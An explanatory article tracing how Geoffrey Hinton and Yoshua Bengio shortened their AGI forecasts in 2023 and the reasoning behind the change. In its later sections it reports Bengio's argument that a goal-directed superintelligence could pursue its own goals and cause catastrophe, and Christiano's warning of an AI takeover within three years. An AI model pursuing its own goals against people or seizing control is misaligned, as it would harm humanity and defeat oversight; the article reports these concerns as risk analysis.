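# How Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shortened their AGI timelines in 2023

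## What the three Turing laureates expected before ChatGPT

Computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Their work underlies deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Before 2023, Hinton and Bengio both expected machines as capable as people to be several decades away or more. That year, each said publicly that such machines could be 5 to 20 years away, but LeCun did not shorten his estimate.

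In AI research, a timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach a given level of ability. Some evidence of Hinton's and Bengio's original timelines dates from before 2023, and some comes from their recollections in 2023, which do not always match the earlier record.

### Three careers in neural networks

A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass signals to one another along connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the outputs improve, and the weights then store what the network has learned. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, Hinton explained to Ford (2018) that people cannot share knowledge by copying weights. They cannot hand over the connection strengths in their brains, which would be useless in a differently wired brain anyway, so they teach one another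 by example.

Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and worked on programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Hinton wrote his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh on neural networks against his adviser's wishes. He later helped introduce backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how each weight should change. LeCun, who was briefly Hinton's postdoctoral researcher, developed the same method independently and went on to develop convolutional networks, which are specialised for images. Bengio built early neural models of language, which represent each word as a set of numbers, and then worked on attention, a mechanism that led to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for the three to meet and swap unpublished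 ideas when few others were interested. In 2012 two of Hinton's students entered ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and cut the error rate of the best existing systems almost in half, using mainly techniques from LeCun's laboratory. Within about two years the rest of the computer vision field had switched to neural networks.

At the end of 2022, Hinton was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a vice president and engineering fellow at Google. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta.

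### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Hinton's phrase in March 2023, "general purpose AI", means effectively the same thing. Bengio used "human-level AI" that year for systems comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks, which is very close to AGI. He reserved "superhuman AI" for more capable systems that outperform people on a vast array of tasks. The phrase "smarter than people" also refers to superhuman AI.

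If two researchers both expect machines to match people in 2040 and clearly surpass them by 2045, a journalist who asks one about AGI and the other about superhuman AI will get answers five years apart, even though the researchers agree. The distance between the two levels is also open to dispute. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post from early 2022, Bengio was confident that people could build AI as smart as themselves, and also smarter AI with fewer biases and more memory. He thought it far from certain that anyone could build AI wildly more intelligent than people, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

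LeCun considers AGI a misnomer, since people's own intelligence is in his view "nowhere near general" (The Next Web, 2024), and he prefers to speak of human-level AI. His objection is to the term and doesn't by itself imply when AI will reach that level. Hinton raised a different difficulty when he told Ford that neural networks would become much better than people at some things while staying much worse at others. If so, there may be no single moment when AI reaches the human level, and a forecaster's date will depend on which lagging skills they count.

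Forecasts also differ in form, so subtracting one kind from another gives a number of years that means very little. "No sooner than" sets the earliest date. Ford asked his interviewees for a midpoint, the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. A 95% confidence interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 95% chance of containing the true date.

### Hinton in 2015 and 2018

In 2015, Hinton gave the keynote speech at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London. As the meeting ended, he told Nick Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said. Khatchadourian (2015) witnessed the conversation and reported it in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the dangers of advanced AI a public topic.

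Hinton gave 2070 as the earliest date, which was then 55 years away. In Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, which Khatchadourian also reported, the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2050, 20 years before Hinton's earliest date. But Hinton's forecast was only a remark at the end of a conference, and he did not define what would arrive in 2070 or explain why he chose that year.

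Three years later he was much vaguer. Ford asked when a machine, or a community of machines, might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton saw "a reasonable amount of probability" that it would happen in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the following decade. This was because he expected neural networks to take "quite a long time" to match people at reasoning. He also doubted that anyone would build a single general-purpose machine, and instead expected communities of systems that share what they learn.

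By 2023 Hinton remembered his old estimate as 30 to 50 years, which does not quite match either of his earlier statements. The minimum he gave in 2015 was longer than 50 years, and the range he gave Ford in 2018 was wide enough to include the late 2020s and the 2030s. His later revision therefore cut several decades from his 2015 estimate but only shifted probability toward the early part of his 2018 range.

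### The radiology forecast

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, a deadline that has since passed. He added, "It might be 10 years", and The New Republic quoted both remarks. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time.

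By the time the ten years ended in 2026, the profession had grown. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the United States had about 10% more active radiologists than a decade earlier, with an average salary of $571,000, and about 4,333 open posts that took an average of 130 days to fill. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hospitals were also short of technicians to run the scanners, and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reported a shortage of 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

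These figures measure employment, but the forecast was about performance. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. That rule protects radiologists' work however good the software gets. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI system more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a human would not.

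Hinton has gradually conceded errors in his 2016 prediction about radiologists. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. A year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. Demand for scans is elastic, so cheaper reading led to more scans. (American radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.) He had also misunderstood the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted images. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but much later than he predicted in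 2016.

LeCun's prediction about radiologists was better. He told Ford in 2018 that more accurate tumour-detection software would not put them out of work, and that they would spend more of the day talking to patients.

Hinton's forecast about medical imaging is weak evidence about his judgement of AGI because it was a single prediction about a narrow skill. It was also consistent with his late date for general intelligence, since he expected machines to become good at interpreting medical images long before they could reason about them. But the forecast was too early, which matters because he later shortened his AGI timeline and could be making the same error.

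### Bengio's refusals

Before 2023, Bengio commented publicly on how far AI had to go but gave no date. According to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, then added, "But ask me again in 10 years". In an interview excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, posted in January 2016, he complained that some people grossly overestimated the progress so far and that the public underestimated how much more science the field needed.

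In *Yoshua Bengio*, another chapter of the 2018 book, Ford pressed Bengio for a best guess at the date of AGI. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," Bengio replied, though he said it would not come in the next few years. He borrowed LeCun's image of researchers near the top of one hill who can see more hills behind it but cannot tell how many. He said the missing pieces included an understanding of cause and effect, and the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, as opposed to the fast intuition of system 1. He also doubted that a computer could learn the meaning of words by reading "lots and lots of text" unless something tied the sentences to real things. A large language model (LLM) learns in very nearly that way. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing.

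Bengio gave the fullest explanation of his refusal to predict AI's progress in a blog post in early 2022. The Montreal newspaper La Presse had printed predictions that AI would be a billion times smarter than the human brain "by the middle of this century", and that it could surpass the brain by 2029. Bengio answered that the best AI researchers could not seriously make such predictions, because they had no consensus on the pace of progress and no scientific basis for forecasting it. Research can stall on one problem for a very long time, he argued, as physics has in trying to unify its forces, or jump ahead after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He thought readers should be warier of a prediction the more exact it looked, and he compared precise dates for superintelligence to the prophecies of Nostradamus. A shorter version of the post ran on 1 February as CTV News' *Could AI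 one day be smarter than the human brain?* (2022).

Bengio argued in the post that governments should start regulating at once because the speed of progress was unknown. That uncertainty meant fast progress could not be ruled out. The post is easy to misread as saying that AGI was far off, but Bengio did not write that.

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that human-level AI had seemed "plausible but decades to centuries away". Elsewhere that year, he gave his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years. In the essay, he also described reading *Human Compatible* (2019) before its publication. In that book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman machines whose aims differ from their own. Bengio accepted the argument intellectually but did not change what he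 worked on. He still believed that AI research was on a good path overall and that the danger would become relevant only in the distant future.

That reasoning depended largely on the belief that human-level AI was far off. Bengio recalled that he and his colleagues therefore assumed it would work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance. He said they also expected society to gain large benefits long before any threat appeared. His recollection is believable, because he would have had trouble ignoring Russell if he had expected such machines in ten years. But he gave the figures only after he had changed his mind, and no earlier document confirms them.

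### LeCun in 2018 and 2022

LeCun was the most willing of the three to give long estimates. He told Ford that AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years". He said the first obstacle was getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do in their first months. He allowed about ten years for that breakthrough to arrive and have practical effects, and said nobody knew how many more obstacles would follow.

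In May 2022 LeCun returned to the subject in a Facebook post, which *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces in full. He wrote that making systems bigger is helpful and necessary, but that some fundamental concepts are still missing. Some of them might be found soon, he said, but researchers cannot predict how long human-level AI will take because they do not know how many they need. His technical case against LLMs grew out of the same missing concepts. The argument in the post is almost the same as the one Bengio had made three months earlier, and in 2022 an outsider would have had trouble telling their positions apart.

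The three laureates' expectations were not unusual among their peers. Eighteen of the 23 people in Ford's book gave him a year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, most of them anonymously, and the average was 2099. Larger surveys from the period mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050.

### PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 4 April 2022, Google announced PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion weights that could explain why a joke was funny. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that gave the general public its first long conversations with a capable LLM. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam.

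## Hinton's revision, March to May 2023

Hinton first gave a shorter timeline in an interview that CBS News recorded on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and broadcast on 25 March. He said he used to think general purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away but now thought it might be "20 years or less". The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) also quoted this remark. When the interviewer asked whether five years was a silly estimate, Hinton said he would not completely rule it out, although a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

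On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He told the paper he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Decoder). He said he obviously no longer thought so, but gave no new estimate.

Later that week, on 3 May, Hinton posted the range of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, adding that he had little confidence in it and might be completely wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* also described the prediction as tentative. He gave the same range to the Guardian, in an interview that Technology Times reposted, but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. He said, "I think people who are confident in this situation are crazy." He also said that LLMs might stall once they had consumed all the documents on the web.

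With those hedges, the outer limits of his forecast were even further apart than in 2018, and readers could easily miss how unsure he was. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, complained that people were discussing how afraid Hinton was and how many experts agreed with him, but ignoring his level of confidence. On 27 May KUNC (2023), an American public radio station, carried a report quoting him as saying that AI with greater general intelligence than a person was "maybe only five years away". Five years was the near end of his range, but the quote on its own sounds like a five-year forecast.

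Hinton also remembered his old estimate differently, as 20 to 50 years in March and 30 to 50 years in May. In March he was forecasting general purpose AI, while in May he was forecasting machines smarter than people, which is a more demanding standard.

Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He also told the Guardian that he left because, at 75, he was no longer as good at technical work, and because his praise for Google would be more credible from outside the company. The departure drew far more attention than the CBS interview, but it cannot explain his new estimate, which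 he gave while he still worked at Google.

### A joke and five years of progress

Hinton changed his mind partly because of what the new models could do. KUNC reported that his alarm came partly from testing a Google chatbot, which appeared to understand a joke he told it. PaLM could also explain new jokes. To do this, a system has to work out what the listener expects and how the punchline upsets that expectation, which takes some of the reasoning that Hinton had expected to come slowly. However, a single joke cannot show how often the chatbot would have failed on others.

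Hinton was also struck by the pace of progress. In an interview with the New York Times, he suggested comparing the AI of 2023 with that of five years earlier and projecting the same change forward. The best language models of 2018 struggled to keep a few paragraphs coherent, while GPT-4 was passing professional exams by 2023.

### Mortal computation

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model and that making models more like the brain would improve them. In his December 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, he looked for a way very low-power hardware might learn.

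Ordinary computers are digital, so any two running the same network with the same weights will give the same output. This exactness takes a lot of electricity. Analog hardware would use the physics of the circuit to do the arithmetic, for example by adding electric currents together. It would need much less power, but no two circuits would behave exactly alike. Each network would have to learn weights suited to its own circuit. Those weights would be useless in any other, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this mortal computation. Brains work the same way, and he told the Guardian that a human brain runs on about 30 watts.

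Backpropagation does not suit such hardware, because it needs an exact description of what every unit did to the signal. Hinton's substitute makes two forward runs through the network. One run uses real data, such as an image of a handwritten digit with the correct label, and the other uses false data, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for real data and low for false data, and no error signal has to travel backwards. The method reached a 1.36% error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits, but backpropagation did about as well with a third as many passes through the training data. On several other small problems the new method did slightly worse, and Hinton did not expect it to replace backpropagation where power was plentiful.

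In that paper Hinton treated mortality as worth accepting for the sake of low power. Within months he drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. He told the Guardian that he had tried to work out how the brain could run the algorithm behind the large models and decided that perhaps it can't, and that the models might be "actually much better than the brain".

### Copies that pool what they learn

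Another advantage of digital networks is that many copies can benefit from text that only one has processed. Engineers can load the same weights into thousands of copies, give each copy different text, and calculate how each should change its weights. They then average the changes and apply the result to every copy. Hinton told the BBC, in a comparison repeated by Fortune (2023), that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. Brains cannot pool what they learn in this way. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said at a conference on 3 May that teaching someone else all he had learned about quantum mechanics would be "a long, painful process".

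A network with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, holds 16 trillion bits. Linguists who compared 17 languages in 2019 found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all of them. At that rate, reading the weights aloud would take about 13,000 years. A 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre link would transfer them in 160 seconds.

The calculation exaggerates the machine's advantage. A teacher can convey a large idea in a few sentences, or a few hundred bits, because the student's existing knowledge fills in the rest. Many of the 16 trillion bits are also redundant, since engineers can often compress a network's weights to a quarter of their size with little loss. And the copies pool only what they learn in training. The chatbots of 2023 ran on fixed weights, so what one copy picked up in a conversation did not reach the others unless the company later trained on it.

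Hinton had already drawn the basic contrast when he spoke to Ford in 2018, so weight sharing alone cannot explain why he changed his mind. By 2023 he had also come to believe that the machines' way of learning was at least as good as the brain's.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

"I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 2 May. His evidence, which Fortune (2023) also reported, was that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though an LLM has between half a trillion and a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He repeated the argument on CBS's 60 Minutes that October, saying the chatbot probably had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections" (quoted in Digital Scholarship).

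Hinton's estimate of how many times more an LLM knows than a person has varied. Brown reported it as a thousand. By early 2024, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years*, Hinton said GPT-4 had thousands of times more knowledge in about 2% of the weights. These figures are impressions of how much an LLM can recall, and nobody can count what a person knows.

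Recalling facts from text is also a small part of what a brain does. Its connections control movement and interpret sight and sound, and a single biological connection may do more than a single weight. An LLM trains on trillions of words, while a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million by the age of 20. So the LLM stores more facts per connection but learns far less from each word than a person does.

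Hinton responded in the MIT Technology Review interview that a trained LLM can learn a new task from a few examples, so people's quick learning no longer looked like magic. The comparison is fair for adults, who also bring years of earlier learning to a new task, but it doesn't explain why the LLM needed so much text to train.

### Why the argument does not give a date

If Hinton is right about all of this, digital networks would overtake people at some point after they learned as well as people do, because thousands of copies can pool their experience. The argument does not establish how soon they will learn that well.

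While Hinton believed that the brain had a better learning method than backpropagation, he had reason to think that human-level AI would have to wait until someone discovered it, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Once he decided that backpropagation was good enough, he no longer had to allow for that wait. That is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than before, but it supports estimates of 10 to 40 years and 5 to 20 years equally well.

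Hinton's numbers rest on extrapolating from five years of progress, which is much weaker evidence. There was no agreed scale for how far AI had come since 2018 or how far it had left to go. Much of the improvement had come from larger networks, more text and more computing power, so progress might slow if companies could not keep increasing all three. Hinton had made a similar extrapolation about radiology in 2016, and that forecast was too early. Bengio used the digital-versus-biological argument later in 2023, but he could not derive a date from it either.

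### "Glorified autocomplete"

Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that LLMs have any understanding to share. In their view, an LLM is glorified autocomplete that learns by predicting the next word, so copies that share weights are only pooling statistics about text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a version of this objection in 2026, as reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He called LLMs "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, who build their picture of the world by living in it. LeCun, too, argues that text alone teaches a machine too little about the world.

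In Rothman's (2023) New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Hinton responded to the charge that language models are just autocomplete. He said that training a system to predict the next word really well forces it to understand what the writer means. On 60 Minutes he described a puzzle he had given GPT-4. The rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint faded to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. Benzinga reported that he later told the Globe and Mail it was "complete rubbish" to call chatbots' correct answers a statistical trick.

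Hinton's reply shows that understanding would help a network predict, but it does not prove that any particular network understands, because superficial shortcuts can also improve prediction. Testing a network on problems it has not seen is the way to distinguish understanding from shortcuts. The paint puzzle is modest evidence of that kind. An AI proof from May 2026 described by Lichtenberg is much better evidence, because it settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Much of Marcus's case in 2026 concerned inner experience, which a machine could lack and still outperform people.

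### The forecast from 2023 to 2026

Hinton has restated his timeline many times since May 2023, in several forms. In February 2024 he gave even odds in the Romanes Lecture, a public lecture at Oxford, and he did so again four months later to BNN Bloomberg (2024). PPC Land reported that in April 2025 he told CBS News there was "a good chance" that superhuman AI would arrive in 10 years or less. That August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he returned to 5 to 20 years. His most recent figure is in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T.

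| Date | Occasion | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS News | General purpose AI in 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | Twitter and the Guardian | Smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| October 2023 | 60 Minutes | May reason better than people in 5 years | About 2028 |
| February 2024 | Romanes Lecture | 50% chance of being smarter than people within 20 years | Even odds by 2044 |
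| April 2025 | CBS News | A good chance of superhuman AI in 10 years or less | By 2035 |
| August 2025 | Ai4 conference | AGI in 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| November 2026 | Before a summit in Dublin | Smarter than people, perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

Hinton's February 2024 forecast was probably more cautious than his May 2023 one, although Analytics India Magazine presented it as a shortened timeline. The February forecast gave a 50% chance by 2044, whereas most people would take the earlier "5 to 20 years" to mean that AI will probably arrive within that time.

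Hinton's estimate of "5 to 20 years" meant 2028 to 2043 in May 2023. When he repeated it in August 2025, it meant 2030 to 2045. Two years is a small shift in a 15-year range, and he may have just been repeating a familiar phrase. He had also said "10 years or less" four months earlier, so the exact figures do not deserve much weight.

Hinton agrees that such forecasts are unreliable. In late 2025 he told US Senator Bernie Sanders that predicting AI was like driving in fog, according to Fortune (2025). He said that the next year or two are fairly clear, but that "we have no idea" what AI will be like a decade from now. About two-thirds of his 5-to-20-year window is more than 10 years out.

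In 2023 Hinton worried that LLMs would run out of text, but by May 2026, Lichtenberg reported, he thought they could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". He argued that a model can draw new conclusions from its beliefs, and that if a conclusion contradicts another belief, the model has found an error to learn from. He compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved enormously once it began to generate its own games. The comparison works best in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. In other fields, a contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong but not which one. Hinton expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, and thought that something at Einstein's level might take up to 20 years.

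His language grew more urgent that autumn. Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). In October Hinton said that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton's radiology forecast was wrong, but it was too early to call his 5-to-20-year forecast wrong, because its window does not open until May 2028. In November Hinton thought that AI capable of developing its own successor was close (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

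Some of the shortest timelines now linked to Hinton came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). B.T. ran Sanganee's report under a headline in which a Nobel-winning professor warns that AI will kill everyone in three years. In the article itself, Hinton says he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within 10 years, and that it was frightening to hear Christiano say it might happen within 18 months.

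## Bengio's revision, spring and summer 2023

On 24 June 2023, Bengio published a range of 5 to 20 years, the same range Hinton had posted seven weeks earlier. Hinton had little confidence in his figures, but Bengio presented his as a 95% confidence interval. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Hinton had commented on a draft of a post that Bengio published in May, and in June Bengio referred readers to Hinton's arguments.

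### From ChatGPT's failures to the pause letter

In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio wrote that he immediately looked for ChatGPT's failures when it came out. He found unusual cases where it produced incoherent text, which suggested that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it usually performed. He came to think that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test (passing for a person in a text conversation), which he had not expected.

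GPT-4, released in March, was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably achieved this without fundamentally changing the design, by using more computing power and training for longer or on better data. OpenAI had not published the design, so this was a guess, but if he was right, some of the progress he had expected to require new ideas had come from scale alone.

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a blog post from the same month, Bengio and his doctoral student Edward Hu argued that scale alone was unlikely to make models reliable. They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Many of those tasks involved reasoning. By June, Bengio thought that "minor algorithmic changes" might close the remaining gap in a few years.

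On 29 March he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as reported in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). He explained why in the post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, citing an "unexpected acceleration" and saying he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He gave no date for human-level AI in the post, and most of the dangers he discussed came from people misusing the technology.

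### System 1, system 2 and GFlowNets

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction between system 1, fast intuition such as recognising a face, and system 2, deliberate reasoning such as multiplying 23 by 47. Bengio thought deep learning had largely captured system 1 but not system 2. In a June 2022 talk, *GFlowNets and System 2 Deep Learning*, he said that current systems lacked understanding, reasoning and the ability to handle situations unlike their training data. By contrast, a person who has always driven on the right can adapt quickly to driving on the left, because most of what they know still applies.

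In their March post, Bengio and Hu blamed part of the problem on how LLMs store and use knowledge. They argued that reasoning needs a model of the world and a way to find answers that fit it. These have very different requirements. For example, the rules of the board game Go are short, but playing it well takes a very large neural network. An LLM uses one network for both jobs, so its picture of the world can become overcomplicated and fail in new situations. Bengio and Hu proposed separating the two jobs. The owners could then train the answer-finding network on as many invented questions as they could afford to run, checking its answers against the world model.

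Their method for training the answer-finder was the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object, such as a molecule or an explanation, in small steps. Each finished object has a score, and training adjusts the choice at every step until the network produces each object with a probability proportional to its score. In *Generative Flow Networks*, Bengio compared this to water flowing from a single source through branching channels, where the flow into each channel sets the chance of taking the corresponding step.

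Suppose a wet road has three possible explanations: rain (with a score of 6), a street-cleaning lorry (3) and a burst pipe (1). A system that looks only for the best explanation will always answer "rain". A trained GFlowNet will answer rain 60% of the time, the lorry 30% and the pipe 10%, so its answers also show how uncertain it should be.

In the August essay, Bengio wrote that he had spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might bridge the system 2 gap. Because of that work, he began to see that his estimates for human-level AI had to change radically. He did not name the method, but his description fits GFlowNets, which his laboratory introduced in 2021.

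In his 2022 post, Bengio said he had rarely been so enthusiastic about a research direction as he was about GFlowNets, but that same year he refused to put a date on AGI, so GFlowNets cannot explain the revision by themselves. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his view of how much work remained. If system 1 was nearly finished and he already had a candidate for system 2, the rest might take only a few years.

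However, researchers tend to be optimistic about their own methods, and GFlowNets had so far worked on fairly narrow problems, such as proposing drug molecules and inferring which variables cause which. Bengio was right that reasoning could improve within a few years, but AI companies improved it with a different method. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make LLMs work through problems in written steps.

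### The May argument

In late May Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post about how people might lose control of AI. He began with two hypotheses. The first was that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. To deny this, he wrote, someone would have to believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what a brain is made of and not only on what it computes. The second was that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because of the digital advantages that Hinton had described. Bengio conceded that evolution had given brains some useful built-in assumptions that AI still lacked.

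From these hypotheses he argued for three claims:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, because researchers already know how to train goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning.
2. Such an AI could do catastrophic harm if its goals did not fully include the well-being of humanity.
3. People could build a dangerous AI of this kind as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence, because nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals would be safe.

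The argument holds whether researchers discover those principles in 2030 or 2130. On timing, Bengio wrote only that superintelligence was closer than most people had expected a year earlier, without giving a number of years.

### The June and August intervals

Bengio gave numbers a month later in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which he answered objections from an imaginary sceptic. He wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his estimate for superhuman intelligence from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. In another answer, he called the new range a 95% confidence interval. Counted from June 2023, it runs from 2028 to 2043.

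In the August essay he gave the same range of 5 to 20 years, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%, and for human-level rather than superhuman AI. If he divided the remaining probability equally between "sooner" and "later", the June interval implies a 97.5% chance of superhuman AI by 2043, while the August interval implies only a 95% chance of human-level AI by then. These figures conflict, because superhuman AI should not arrive before human-level AI. Bengio may have become slightly less sure over the summer, but he more likely meant both percentages loosely, to convey that he was very confident.

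The FAQ also contains a poll that readers can use to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Of its four statements, only statement A concerns timing. It reads, in essence, that within 10 years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost affordable to a midsize company, assuming that regulation and society do not change in relevant ways. This differs from a forecast of when superhuman AI will exist, because the statement could be true before anyone had built one, or false even if a giant company had built one at enormous expense.

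Bengio's interval does not determine the answer to statement A, even without the cost condition. If his forecast was a symmetrical bell curve, it was centred on 12.5 years, and the chance of superhuman AI within 10 years was about 26%. If he thought superhuman AI was as likely to take half his central estimate as twice that estimate, the centre was 10 years and the chance was 50%. He wrote of a "significant non-zero probability" that researchers would find the missing pieces within the next decade, which is consistent with either figure.

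### How much evidence the change would need

Bengio gave no confidence level for his old range of 20 to 100 years. If it was also a 95% interval, he used to think there was a 2.5% chance of superhuman AI within 20 years, compared with 97.5% by June 2023.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to justify such a change. A person's new odds should equal their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A chance of 2.5% is odds of 1 to 39, and a chance of 97.5% is odds of 39 to 1. To justify going from one to the other, Bengio needed evidence about 1,500 times (39 × 39) more likely if superhuman AI was less than 20 years away than if it was further off.

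ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not such strong evidence. Suppose systems that good were certain to exist by 2023 in any world where superhuman AI arrives by 2043. To be evidence that strong, they would still need to have had less than a 1 in 1,500 chance of existing by 2023 in a world where it arrives later. But it is easy to imagine machines that master language in the 2020s and do not learn to reason reliably until the 2060s.

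The required strength depends on how literally one takes each range.

| Old chance within 20 years | New chance within 20 years | How many times likelier the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 1,521 |
| 10% | 97.5% | 351 |
| 25% | 97.5% | 117 |
| 25% | 75% | 9 |

Bengio's old range was probably loose. He published it only after he had abandoned it, and in August he remembered it as "decades to centuries", which is longer. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that dangerous AI was far in the future. He was working to make AI smarter at the time and wanted to feel good about his work. A belief held partly for comfort was probably not a careful estimate, and he may never have thought the chance of arrival within 20 years was as low as 2.5%.

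Even if Bengio's old range was loose and he had always seen a 25% chance of superhuman AI within 20 years, his new interval would still have required evidence 117 times likelier if superhuman AI was that close than if it was not. The new interval was probably also too narrow. In the same FAQ he wrote that superhuman AI "could still be decades in the future" and that he hoped it was, but his interval allowed only a 2.5% chance that it would take more than 20 years. A move from 25% to 75% would still have been a large revision, but it would have needed evidence only nine times likelier, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could plausibly have provided.

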